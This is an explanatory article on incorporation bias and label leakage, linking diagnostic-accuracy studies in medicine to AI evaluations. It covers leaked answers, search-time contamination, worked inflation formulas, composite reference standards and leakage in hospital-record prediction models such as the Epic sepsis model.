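# Incorporation bias in AI evaluations: when the answer leaks into the input

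## What is incorporation bias, and how does it arise in AI evaluations?

Incorporation bias is a flaw in studies that measure the accuracy of a medical test. It arises when researchers use the test's own results to help decide the correct answers they score it against. The test is then partly compared with itself, so its measured accuracy is too high.

The same flaw and related ones occur in evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI evaluation gives a model a set of items, such as exam questions, patient records or programming tasks, and compares its outputs with reference answers. Sometimes the model's input contains the answer or a trace of it. Sometimes the people who wrote the answer key worked from the same material they later gave to the model. In either case, a high score is weaker evidence of ability than it appears to be. Medical researchers have terms for these problems,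 and most of them also apply to AI.

### How researchers measure the accuracy of a test

A diagnostic-accuracy study evaluates a test, called the index test, for a disease or state that doctors want to detect, called the target condition. The reference standard is the procedure researchers use to decide which patients count as having the condition. It may be a tissue sample, an autopsy, a better scan, expert judgment or the patient's later course. Researchers apply the index test and the reference standard to the same patients and count how often the two agree.

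Mater, Shroff and colleagues (2008), in *Test characteristics of neuroimaging in the emergency department evaluation of children*, studied how well imaging reveals a failed shunt. A shunt is a tube that drains excess fluid from the head, and if it breaks or gets blocked, pressure can build up to a life-threatening level. The team reviewed two years of emergency visits by children with shunts at a children's hospital in Toronto. In 386 of the visits, the child had a CT scan of the head.

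| | Shunt malfunction | No malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| CT abnormal | 80 (true positives) | 44 (false positives) |
| CT normal | 51 (false negatives) | 211 (true negatives) |
| Total | 131 | 255 |

The test flagged 80 of the 131 cases with the condition, and this share, 61%, is its sensitivity. It cleared 211 of the 255 cases without the condition, and this share, 83%, is its specificity.

Describing a test takes both numbers, because a useless test can still have a high "accuracy". *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) discusses a study of American police officers trained to recognize drug impairment. The officers said that every driver they examined had taken drugs. They were right 94% of the time because 94% of those drivers, all of whom were already under arrest, had drugs in their blood.

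### When the test helps to write the answer

In the shunt study, Mater and colleagues counted a shunt as malfunctioning if a neurosurgeon operated to revise it. That was sensible in the absence of a better criterion, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding whether to operate.

Take a child whose shunt has failed but whose CT looks normal. A surgeon who trusts the scan sends the child home, the study records "no malfunction", and the scan's miss enters the table as a true negative. The opposite mistake can vanish too. An abnormal scan persuades a surgeon to operate on a working shunt, the operation counts as proof of malfunction, and a false alarm becomes a true positive. (The study also excluded nine visits by children who came back within two weeks with the same complaint, which is where some of the misses might have surfaced.)

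Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 211 true negatives were in fact failed shunts and 10 of the 80 true positives were needless operations. Sensitivity would fall from 61% to 50% (70 of 141), and specificity from 83% to 78% (191 of 245), because the original figures counted the scan's errors as correct when the surgeons acted on them.

Mater and colleagues acknowledged the problem. Worster and Carpenter argued in a commentary in the same issue of the journal, *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (2008), that the bias did little harm here. The study had concluded that imaging misses many failed shunts, and the bias could only have made imaging look better than it is, so the conclusion stands. They were more concerned about studies that report excellent results. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluations. A model that scores badly even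 when the input contains the answer would be unlikely to do better without it, but much of a very high score might come from the leak.

Some studies are more plainly circular. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) cites one that reported how well the blood protein troponin T predicts major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised troponin T. The paper adds that whenever the reference standard is the treating doctor's own diagnosis, the study measures how well the test predicts what doctors will conclude, which is not the question it set out to answer.

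Researchers sometimes accept the bias knowingly. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol for a comparison of two kinds of bowel scan, explains that no single test settles whether Crohn's disease is active in the small bowel, so a panel of experts has to weigh all the evidence. Showing the panel the scans under study makes their measured accuracy too high, but without those scans the panel may get the diagnosis wrong. The panel could decide first without the scans and then again with them, but the investigators judged this impractical for a study of that size.

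Medical researchers know the direction of the bias better than its size. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2004) reviewed the literature in *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* and found evidence on its effect lacking. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, quote a later estimate by Rutjes and others (2006). It uses the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the product of the two correct cells of the table divided by the product of the two wrong ones (about 7.5 for the CT scans above). This ratio was 1.4 times as high in studies with incorporation bias as in studies without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, which is compatible with both no effect and a near tripling.

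Statistics can't remove incorporation bias afterwards either. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review that covers AI-assisted methods, encountered this problem in studies of traditional Chinese medicine. Practitioners define a "syndrome" partly by how the tongue looks, and the studies tested how well the tongue's appearance identifies the syndrome. The review concludes that pooling the results can't make the test independent of the diagnosis it is checked against.

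### Review, verification and spectrum bias

Review bias arises when someone interprets the index test or the reference standard while knowing the other's result. For example, radiologists are more likely to find signs of pneumonia on a chest film when the accompanying notes strongly suggest it. Kane distinguishes test review bias, in which the person interpreting the index test knows the reference result, from diagnostic review bias, in which the person interpreting the reference standard knows the index test result.

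Verification bias arises when the result of the index test influences which cases researchers check against the reference standard, or how they check them. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without. The pain looks worthless as a sign of appendicitis only because children without it rarely had surgery. Statisticians have formulas that correct for some distortions of this kind.

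Spectrum bias is a gap between measured and real performance that arises because a study's mix of cases differs from the mix doctors see in practice. One blood test for acute heart failure had a specificity of 76% among emergency patients who were short of breath. Kohn and colleagues estimate that its specificity would have been about 82% if the study had excluded 72 patients who had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for another reason.

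Researchers disagree on where incorporation bias ends and review bias begins. Worster and Carpenter use "incorporation bias" both when the index test helps determine the reference standard and when the reference standard helps determine the result of the index test. Kohn and colleagues also count it as incorporation when experts who set the reference diagnosis have seen the index test. *Accuracy of musculoskeletal imaging for the diagnosis of polymyalgia rheumatica*, a systematic review, distinguishes the two terms, as do the QUADAS checklists that reviewers use to grade such studies. The narrow usage is more helpful for AI because the two directions need different fixes.

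The shunt study shows that a study can prevent information from leaking in one direction but not the other. A neuroradiologist reread every scan without knowing the earlier reports or what had happened to the child, so knowledge of the operation could not influence the reading. The surgeons were not blinded in this way.

### From patients to test items

The parts of a diagnostic study have counterparts in an AI evaluation.

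| Part of the study | Shunt study | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | One emergency visit | One item: a question, a patient case, a coding task |
| Index test | The CT scan, as the neuroradiologist read it | The model's output on the item |
| Reference standard | Whether a surgeon revised the shunt | The label, answer key, test suite or judge |
| Target condition | A malfunctioning shunt | What the answer key is meant to capture, such as the true diagnosis or a working program |
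| Result | Sensitivity and specificity | Often just the share of items answered correctly |

A CT scanner images the patient directly, but a language model is usually given text that a person or another model has written, selected or shortened, often long after the events and sometimes specifically for the evaluation. An evaluator therefore has to check where the input came from, as well as whether the model's output contributed to the answer key. For AI evaluations, the definition of incorporation bias has to include cases in which either the index test or the material it is given forms part of the reference standard.

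### Three ways for input and answer to depend on each other

People who use the term "incorporation bias" loosely in AI may mean either of two structures, which run in opposite directions. AI systems that look things up introduce a third.

In **strict incorporation**, the input is used to make the label. For example, suppose a model reads a radiologist's report and predicts whether the patient has pneumonia, and a clerk assigned the label "pneumonia" by reading the same report.

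Dentistry provides a well-documented example. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the root tips of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image that the model received, and in one more they could not tell what the reference standard was. When researchers compared ordinary dental radiographs of human cadavers with the tissue itself, a single digital radiograph showed only 27% of the diseased sites. If a lesion does not show on the radiograph, neither the dentist who labels the image nor the model can see it, and their shared miss counts as agreement.

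Alkhattab and Bokhary work out what this could do to a reported figure. Let Se(AI) and Sp(AI) be the model's sensitivity and specificity against the dentist's labels, and Se(H) the dentist's own sensitivity against the disease. If the model's output depends on the disease only through what the dentist would have marked, then

true sensitivity = Se(AI) × Se(H) + (1 − Sp(AI)) × (1 − Se(H)).

The first term covers diseased teeth that both the dentist and the model flagged. The second covers diseased teeth that the dentist missed and the model flagged by chance, at its usual false-alarm rate. With a reported sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.98 and a dentist who sees 27% of the disease, the result is 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 0.26. This figure illustrates one scenario and is not a correction of the reported sensitivity. A model that detects signs the dentist overlooks would do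 better, and one that flags even fewer of the diseased teeth the dentist missed would do worse.

Results for one commercial product suggest how much the choice of reference can matter. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when the reference was people's readings of the same radiographs, and 47.9% in a different study that used three-dimensional scans as the reference. The two studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the choice of reference.

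Alkhattab and Bokhary reserve the term "incorporation bias" for cases in which the model's own output enters the label, and they found no sign of that in the 44 studies. They call the problem described here correlated errors on a shared source. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Hiding the model's output from the labeler prevents the narrow kind of incorporation, but when an image could mislead both the model and the labeler, the label has to come from information the model did not receive. They also point out that a same-image label is adequate for a modest claim, such as that a model marks what an expert would mark on the radiograph.

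In the reverse case, the label, or knowledge of it, gets into the input. In a hypothetical example, a model must name a patient's tumor from a case summary that a doctor wrote after the biopsy had identified it.

The medical literature calls this review bias, or more exactly test review bias, because the index test is done with knowledge of the reference result. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) describes how it can arise in tests of diagnostic AI. Benchmark builders cannot examine a real patient again, so they start from hospital records. They often take the opening description of the case from the discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known. If the model orders a test the patient never had, a simulator makes up the result, and that simulator has usually been given the full record, including the final diagnosis.

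Clinical studies prevent review bias by hiding the outcome from the person who interprets the test. AI evaluations that use written cases need to hide it from the person who writes the case. A writer who knows that the patient had a bowel obstruction may avoid the word "obstruction" but still mention exactly the complaints that point to it.

Incorporation bias can arise when one document supplies both the test item and the material that the system consults. For example, an evaluator might take a tax question from a post on an accountant's blog, and the model's search tool might return the same post.

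Incorporation bias can arise even when the question contains no hint and the answer key is sound. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) studies it in programs that diagnose rare diseases. Such a program compares a patient's symptoms with the disease profiles in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public catalog of which symptoms belong to which disease, and ranks the diseases by how well they match. The test patients come from published case reports, but the catalog's curators also add symptoms from published case reports to the disease profiles. The same patient's symptoms can therefore appear both in the question and in the profile used to answer it.

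Ahmed and colleagues call this reflexive evidence bias. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) warns that the same overlap can inflate scores even though the program never sees the text of the case. None of the four older terms quite fits, since blood tests and scans don't draw on a library. The fix is also different, because the evaluator has to remove the evidence that came from the test case from the library, or use a version of the library from before the case was published.

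One evaluation can have more than one of these problems. Authors usually know the diagnosis when they write a case report, so a benchmark built on published reports may have questions shaped by hindsight, and its reference material may also contain copies of those questions.

### Training contamination and shortcut learning

Two better-known problems produce similar symptoms, namely high test scores that do not hold up in use.

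Training contamination means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data. In the cases above, the model instead receives the answer during the test, through the text, image or tools it is given. An evaluator can distinguish the two by removing the suspect passage from the input. The score will fall if it depended on that passage, but it may not change if the model memorized the answers.

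The disease-ranking programs show that leakage can occur without contamination. Ahmed and colleagues point out that these programs are not trained on patients in the usual sense, and that all their information about a disease comes from the catalog's profiles. They store no past cases that could contain an answer. Leakage and contamination are harder to tell apart in a large language model with a search tool, because the same web page may appear in both its training data and its search results.

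Shortcut learning means that a model relies on a feature that merely correlates with the label. For example, a model might detect pneumonia partly from the markings of a portable X-ray machine, because the sickest patients are X-rayed in bed. Those markings are on the film before anyone makes a diagnosis, so the model can use them for new patients too. The shortcut may therefore keep working in that hospital but fail in one that uses its machines differently. A leaked answer is unavailable for new patients in any hospital, because nobody has written it yet when the decision has to be made.

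In practice, it can be hard to tell legitimate evidence from hindsight. Zhu and colleagues found that the words in the case summaries that most helped a simple text classifier included "melena", the black stool that points to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus", which goes with a blocked bowel. A model can fairly use these details if patients reported them on arrival, though it may be matching words where a doctor would reason. But if a summary's author picked them out because the diagnosis was already known, they are hindsight. The summary reads the same either way. Notes from the emergency doctor who first saw the patient might have settled the question, but the hospital records that Zhu and colleagues used don't contain them.

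## What counts as a leak, and how far can it raise a score?

Information about the answer is a leak only if the claim being tested assumes that the model doesn't have it. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues defined leakage as information about the prediction target that "should not be legitimately available" to the model. Whether information is legitimate depends on what the evaluator wants to show with the score.

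Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They describe a leak as creating a link between input and outcome that exists in the test data but not in the cases the paper makes claims about, so whether something is a leak depends on those claims. Suppose a study trains and tests a model on tissue images from the same patients. This is leakage if the paper claims that the model works for new patients, but not if it claims only that the model works for patients it has already seen.

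### The same information under different claims

Evaluators use scores to support at least three kinds of claim. The first is that a model is useful, meaning that it gives good answers with everything its users will have at decision time, when it would have to answer in real use. The second is that it can handle new cases, which nobody has solved yet. The third is that it is capable of unaided reasoning, meaning that it can work out the answer from the question and its own knowledge, without looking anything up or seeing anyone else's conclusion.

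Suppose a model reads a woman's record when she arrives at a hospital and lists her diagnoses. The answer key is the list her doctors wrote when she went home. It includes diabetes, which her old record mentions because her family doctor found it ten years ago. If the hospital wants a complete list of problems for every new arrival, the model may use that record, because future patients will usually have one too. But if the developer claims the model finds diabetes that doctors have missed, the mention in the record is a leak, and copying it should not count toward the model's score.

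Timing matters more in another invented case. At ten o'clock a doctor suspects that a feverish man has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and starts antibiotics. At noon a model estimates his risk of sepsis. The antibiotic order is a fair input if the hospital uses the estimate to plan that night's intensive-care beds, but it is a leak if the estimate is meant to prompt treatment, because a useful warning would have to come before ten.

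Checking that the information existed before the model made its prediction is therefore not enough. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* also uses antibiotics for sepsis as an example, and warns that information from before anyone knew the label can still leak it. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) likewise finds the common "no time machine" rule too simple, and describes both appropriate and inappropriate leakage in real clinical models. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a study that used blood-pressure drugs as an input to predict high blood pressure. They think only someone who knows the field can judge whether an input is legitimate, so they ask researchers to justify their inputs in writing.

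Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, show how much a model can learn from doctors' behavior alone. They trained models on patients' basic details and the hospital's list of charges for the first day, which records the tests and drugs that doctors ordered but no test results. The models ranked patients by risk of death almost as well as published models that used full records (0.89 against 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They still see uses for such predictions, such as helping a hospital find cases where the doctors' actions suggest a low risk but a model that reads the scan predicts a higher one. But they argue that a model meant to guide individual decisions should first score higher than a model based on doctors' actions alone.

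An open web connection raises the same problem outside medicine. Suppose an assistant answers technical questions about a software product, and somebody has already answered one of the test questions on a public forum. If customers will mostly ask questions with published answers, finding the post is a legitimate part of the task. If the developer claims that the assistant can solve new problems, the post is a leak, but the software's manual is not. If the developer claims that the assistant can reason without outside help, the manual is a leak too.

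| Information the model can reach | Claim: useful in practice | Claim: handles new cases | Claim: reasons unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes listed in the old record | Fair | Leak, if the model gets credit for finding diabetes | Leak, if the model gets credit for finding diabetes |
| Antibiotics already started for suspected sepsis | Fair for planning beds, a leak for deciding whether to treat | Leak | Leak |
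| Forum post that answers the test question | Fair, if users' questions will also have published answers | Leak | Leak |
| Software manual | Fair | Fair | Leak |

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't automatically support the others. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that stronger claims need more evidence, and that even a well-supported claim about a capability doesn't show how a model will perform in practice. For example, a model that reasons well unaided could still be useless in a hospital if it misreads the records there, while another could be very useful because it finds other people's answers quickly.

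### Real workers look things up too

Some would object that this is too strict about search. Doctors consult reference works and colleagues, and programmers read forums. An evaluation that blocks internet access tests the model under conditions its users will never impose, so the resulting low score may matter little to them.

This is a good argument against banning search from every evaluation, but a search result is fair only if the same kind of information will be available in real use. A doctor can look up a drug dose for the next patient, but not that patient's diagnosis, because nobody has published it. The answer to an exam question is often online because people share exam questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents that search the web, noting that finding a page with the answer will not help with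 questions that are not online.

The objection does affect how evaluators should measure a leak. The clean score is the score the same model gets on the same items when the evaluator removes or blocks the leaked information. If the claim is about usefulness, the model should keep every legitimate source. Turning off search removes the manual as well as the forum post, so the drop in score reflects the loss of legitimate help as well as the loss of the leak.

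### How much a leak adds to the score

Inflation is the reported score minus the clean score. It depends on how many items have a leak, how often the model uses it, and how much better the model does as a result:

inflation = exposure × rate of use × (accuracy when the model uses the leak − accuracy it would have had on those same items without it).

Exposure is the share of all items in which leaked information is present or accessible to the model. The rate of use is the share of those exposed items on which the model relies on the leak. Items without a leak, and items whose leak the model ignores, add the same amount to the reported score and the clean score, so they don't affect the difference between the two.

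Take a test of 1,000 items with an exposure of 0.40 and a rate of use of 0.75. The leak is within reach on 400 items and the model uses it on 300. With the leak it gets 97% of those 300 right, or 291. If it would have got 60% of them right without help, or 180, the leak has added 111 correct answers:

0.40 × 0.75 × (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.111, or 11.1 percentage points.

Now suppose that a stronger model would have got 90% of the same 300 items right anyway. The leak adds only 21 correct answers:

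0.40 × 0.75 × (0.97 − 0.90) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

Both models took 30% of their answers from a leak, but this inflated the weaker model's score more than five times as much as the stronger model's. The share of answers a model takes from a leak therefore doesn't measure how much the leak inflates its score.

Real results vary at least as widely. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research, Google's web-research agent, had visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. Yet it scored only two points higher with web search (99%) than without it (97%). By contrast, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports that removing access to the answers lowered the score on one set of research questions by about 45 points.

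The clean accuracy also limits how much a leak can add. If the weaker model had used every leak and answered every exposed item correctly, the inflation would have been 0.40 × (1 − 0.60), or 16 points, assuming it would have got 60% of those items right without the leaks. For the stronger model the limit is 4 points. So strong models may show little inflation on easy tests even when leaks are widespread.

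A leak that raises a score by only 2.1 points can still hide most of a model's mistakes. On the 300 items where it used the leak, the stronger model made 9 errors, but it would have made 30 without the leak. The inflated score would badly mislead someone who wants to know how often the model fails.

A leak can also lower a score, in which case the term in brackets is negative. Wang and colleagues found websites that listed the answer options in a different order from the test, which at first misled the agent. An agent that copies "C" from such a page may fail a question it could have solved.

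### Why each term is hard to observe

Evaluators can often count exposed items by searching the inputs or the pages a model opened, but it is harder to establish whether the model used them. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) studies systems that write answers from supplied documents. For each item the answer should contain, it checks whether the item appears in the documents and whether it appears in the system's answer. It then computes the share of those items in the documents that also appear in the answers. This share is close to the rate of use but can overstate it, since a model may already know an item and ignore the document.

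The accuracy the model would have had without the leak is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe it on a run in which the model used the leak. The model's accuracy on the unexposed items can be a poor substitute, because old and popular questions may be both easier and more widely copied. If the stronger model gets 60% on the unexposed items, an evaluator who puts that figure into the formula will report 11.1 points of inflation instead of the true 2.1. Wang and colleagues compare questions with and without leaks, so they have to assume that the two groups are equally hard.

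An experiment can avoid the assumption by testing the same items with and without the leak. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this for training contamination. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values. Only one value makes the program behave correctly, and nothing in the task reveals which. Singh then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. One adapter in each pair learned the answers to half of the tasks and the other learned the rest, so every task was tested both with and without exposure to its answer.

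Without exposure, the two models Singh tested scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. Exposure raised their scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. These gains are small for models whose training included every answer many times. If a model chose the right answer whenever it remembered it and guessed otherwise, the gains would mean that it remembered only about 4% to 14% of the answers. The size of the gains depends on Singh's settings, including how strongly the adapters acted on the model, so the results are weak evidence about commercial systems. But they show that a model can be exposed to every answer and still use few of them.

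The formula also depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the technical assistant's developer claims only that it is useful. Suppose also that one in ten customer questions has a published answer, compared with four in ten test questions. Only the extra exposure in the test counts as inflation. With the weaker model's figures, and assuming that it uses published answers as often in the test as in real use, the test overstates its usefulness by (0.40 − 0.10) × 0.75 × 0.37, or 8.3 points.

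### When a leak changes which model looks better

If a leak adds the same number of points to every model's score, their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if models differ in how much they are exposed to the leak, how often they use it or how much accuracy they gain from it, and the resulting difference in inflation is larger than the gap between their clean scores.

Such differences are likely. A model with a search tool can reach pages that a model without one can't, and some models search more persistently than others. Even when two models have equal access, a leak can raise the weaker one's score more. Suppose the two models in the example do equally well on the 700 items where they don't use a leak. In a clean test, the stronger one would lead by 9 points because it would get 90 more of the other 300 items right. With the leak, both get 291 of those 300 right and the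 models tie. A buyer who compared their reported scores would see no reason to pay more for the stronger one.

### When the test helps to define illness

The formula above applies when the answer gets into the input. Strict incorporation, in which the test under study helps set the answer key, needs a separate calculation.

When there is no perfect way to tell who is ill, researchers sometimes combine several imperfect tests into a composite reference standard. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) examines a common rule that counts a patient as ill if at least one test is positive. Its example is chlamydia, which often causes no symptoms and has no perfect test. Adding tests to the rule catches more ill people, but it also labels more healthy people as ill, unless the tests never give false positives.

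The distortion gets worse if the index test is one of the tests in the rule. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill. The index test is a blood test with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, and a swab test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The tests are conditionally independent, which means that among ill patients, the swab is as likely to miss those the blood test detects as those it misses, and that among healthy patients, the two tests' false alarms are likewise unrelated. Therefore 0.70 × 0.80 × 200 = 112 of the ill patients test positive on both, and the same method gives the other counts.

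| Result | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 112 | 4 | 116 |
| Only the blood test positive | 28 | 76 | 104 |
| Only the swab positive | 48 | 36 | 84 |
| Both tests negative | 12 | 684 | 696 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If researchers count everyone with at least one positive test as ill, they record 304 ill patients. The blood test was positive in 220 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 220/304, or 72.4%. All 696 patients they record as healthy had a negative blood test, so the test's apparent specificity is 100%.

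The specificity would be perfect no matter how inaccurate the blood test was, because the rule counts every patient with a positive result as ill. This makes false alarms impossible by definition, so the 80 healthy people whom the test wrongly flagged count as successes.

A coin would score better than the blood test. If we tossed one for each patient and counted heads as a positive result, about 500 patients would test positive. The swab would be positive in about 100 of the other 500, so the rule would label about 600 patients as ill. The coin would have an apparent sensitivity of 500/600, or 83%, and a specificity of 100%. Under this rule, a test scores higher if it is positive more often, whether or not the patients are ill.

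Software evaluators could make the same mistake. If they count a security flaw as real whenever either of two AI tools reports it, no report from either tool can be counted as a false alarm.

### Why an independent but imperfect reference errs the other way

Suppose the researchers see the problem and use the swab alone as the reference standard. The swab classifies 200 patients as ill and 800 as healthy. The blood test is positive in 116 of the 200 ill patients, for an apparent sensitivity of 58%, and negative in 696 of the 800 healthy patients, for an apparent specificity of 87%.

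| What defines illness | Sensitivity of the blood test | Specificity of the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 70% | 90% |
| Either test positive | 72.4% | 100% |
| Swab alone | 58% | 87% |

Both figures are now too low, because the study counts the swab's mistakes against the blood test. The swab labels 40 healthy people as ill. The blood test clears 36 of them, and the study records these as misses. The swab also overlooks 40 ill people. The blood test detects 28 of them, and the study records these as false alarms.

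The blood test looks worse here only because the two tests make their mistakes on different patients. Kohn and colleagues consider this less common. More often, both tests miss the same mild or early cases, which makes accuracy look too high, as can happen when a dentist and a model read the same radiograph.

In one study of whooping cough, researchers examined 212 patients with fits of coughing and concluded from a combination of tests that 27 had the infection. A genetic test was positive in 10 of those 27, a sensitivity of 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional reference standard, was positive in only 8. The genetic test was positive in 5 of those 8, so a study that relied on culture would have reported a sensitivity of 62.5%. It would also have counted the 5 infections that the genetic test found and culture missed as false alarms. Using culture as the reference would therefore have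 made the genetic test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low.

Answer keys for AI models contain mistakes too, and these can push scores in either direction. If 5 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a model that copies the key from a website scores 100%. A score above 95% would therefore suggest that the model saw the key, learned from sources with the same mistakes, or made matching errors by luck.

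## How do medical records leak the outcome to prediction models?

Researchers train models to predict death, infection and other outcomes using records that hospitals keep for treatment and billing. They usually get the finished record, including everything staff added after the event the model is meant to predict. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) warns of three kinds of leak. A temporal leak uses later information to predict an earlier event, an outcome leak puts the outcome itself among the inputs, and a test-train leak lets information about the test patients into the training data. One carelessly chosen input can cause more than one kind of leak.

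### Inputs recorded after the outcome

American hospitals translate each stay into billing codes from the International Classification of Diseases, a standard list of diagnoses. Staff may enter and revise the codes during the stay, but they finalize them only after the patient has left or died. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can "predict" death in hospital from these codes alone, without vital signs, test results or drugs. The study used records of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. About 2% of the patients' 422,534 admissions ended in death.

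All three types of model did extremely well, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.971 to 0.976. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen admission that ended in death than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. These models ranked about 97 of every 100 such pairs correctly, which is better than published models that used far more of the same records.

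The codes behind the predictions explain why. In the simplest of the three models, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. These figures are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for brain death runs from 13 to 948. A code for brain death more or less restates the outcome, and one for palliative care often means that doctors already expected the patient to die. A doctor who wanted a forecast early in the stay would not have had any of these codes.

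Deleting the most obvious codes would not solve the problem. One of the models also relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that doctors attend to such minor complaints when a patient is stable, so the code would be a sign that the patient survived.

To find out how common the practice is, they reviewed 100 frequently cited studies that built prediction models on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. In 92 of them, the model predicted something that happened during the same stay, and 37 of those 92 (40%) used that stay's codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this.

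The 37 published results may still be useful. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun those models without the codes, and some of the models may have had so much other information that the codes added little. Some codes also describe things that doctors knew on the first day, such as diabetes, high blood pressure or a broken leg. A model limited to what was on file at decision time would give a score without leakage. Ramadan and colleagues did not train one, so they did not measure the inflation even for their own models.

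Legitimate codes are hard to separate from those that leak the outcome. Hospitals flag the diagnoses that a patient already had on arrival, but this doesn't solve the problem because staff assign the flag after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting items by the time the record system stored them. Researchers can also use only codes from earlier admissions, provided that nobody edited them later in a billing dispute.

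A leaked input can also raise a model's score only slightly. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) describes a model that estimates, 48 hours after a patient enters intensive care, whether the patient will die in hospital. The researchers discovered that an earlier version had received the total length of the stay in intensive care, which nobody knows at 48 hours. After they removed it, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834, but they rescaled some other inputs at the same time, so the leak may not account for the whole drop. Long stays are associated with a higher risk of death, but much less closely than a code that means the patient is dead.

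### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

Data recorded before a model makes its prediction can still reveal what the doctors think. Sepsis is the best-studied case, because doctors who suspect it order tests and drugs within minutes, and those orders go straight into the record.

The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most widely used warning systems in American hospitals. Its first version, released in 2018, calculated a risk score from data in the patient's record, including antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these stays. The model produced a new score every 20 minutes, and the team took the highest score from each stay. They did this three times, counting a shorter part of the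 stay each time.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any order that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis, so it can't be used to judge an early warning. The second row shows the result of the usual test for such a model. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor circulation) before the patient met the formal criteria. When Kamran and colleagues left out everything after the first such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

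Copying the doctors may explain only part of this fall, because there is also less data of every kind earlier in the stay, and any model would do worse with less. To check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no doctors' orders among its inputs. When they counted only predictions made before the first order, its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 9 points compared with 15 for the Epic model. If having less data lowers both models' AUROC equally, the orders account for only about 6 of the 15 points. This is a crude estimate, since the two models differ in other ways too.

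The scoring method may also have lowered the last figure. A patient whom doctors treat after five hours has far fewer scores, and so fewer chances of a high one, than a patient who stays for four days without sepsis. This might explain why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5, when a merely uninformative model would be expected to get about 0.5.

These distinctions matter less to a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors notice anything. Information recorded after the first order comes too late, regardless of why it helps the model, so the whole difference between the second and third rows counts as inflation.

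Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that an Epic spokesperson disputed the finding, replying that other organizations had studied the same model with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. The finding and Epic's reply could both be true, because an alert that arrives after a blood culture might still get a busy team to start antibiotics sooner. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no such improvement.

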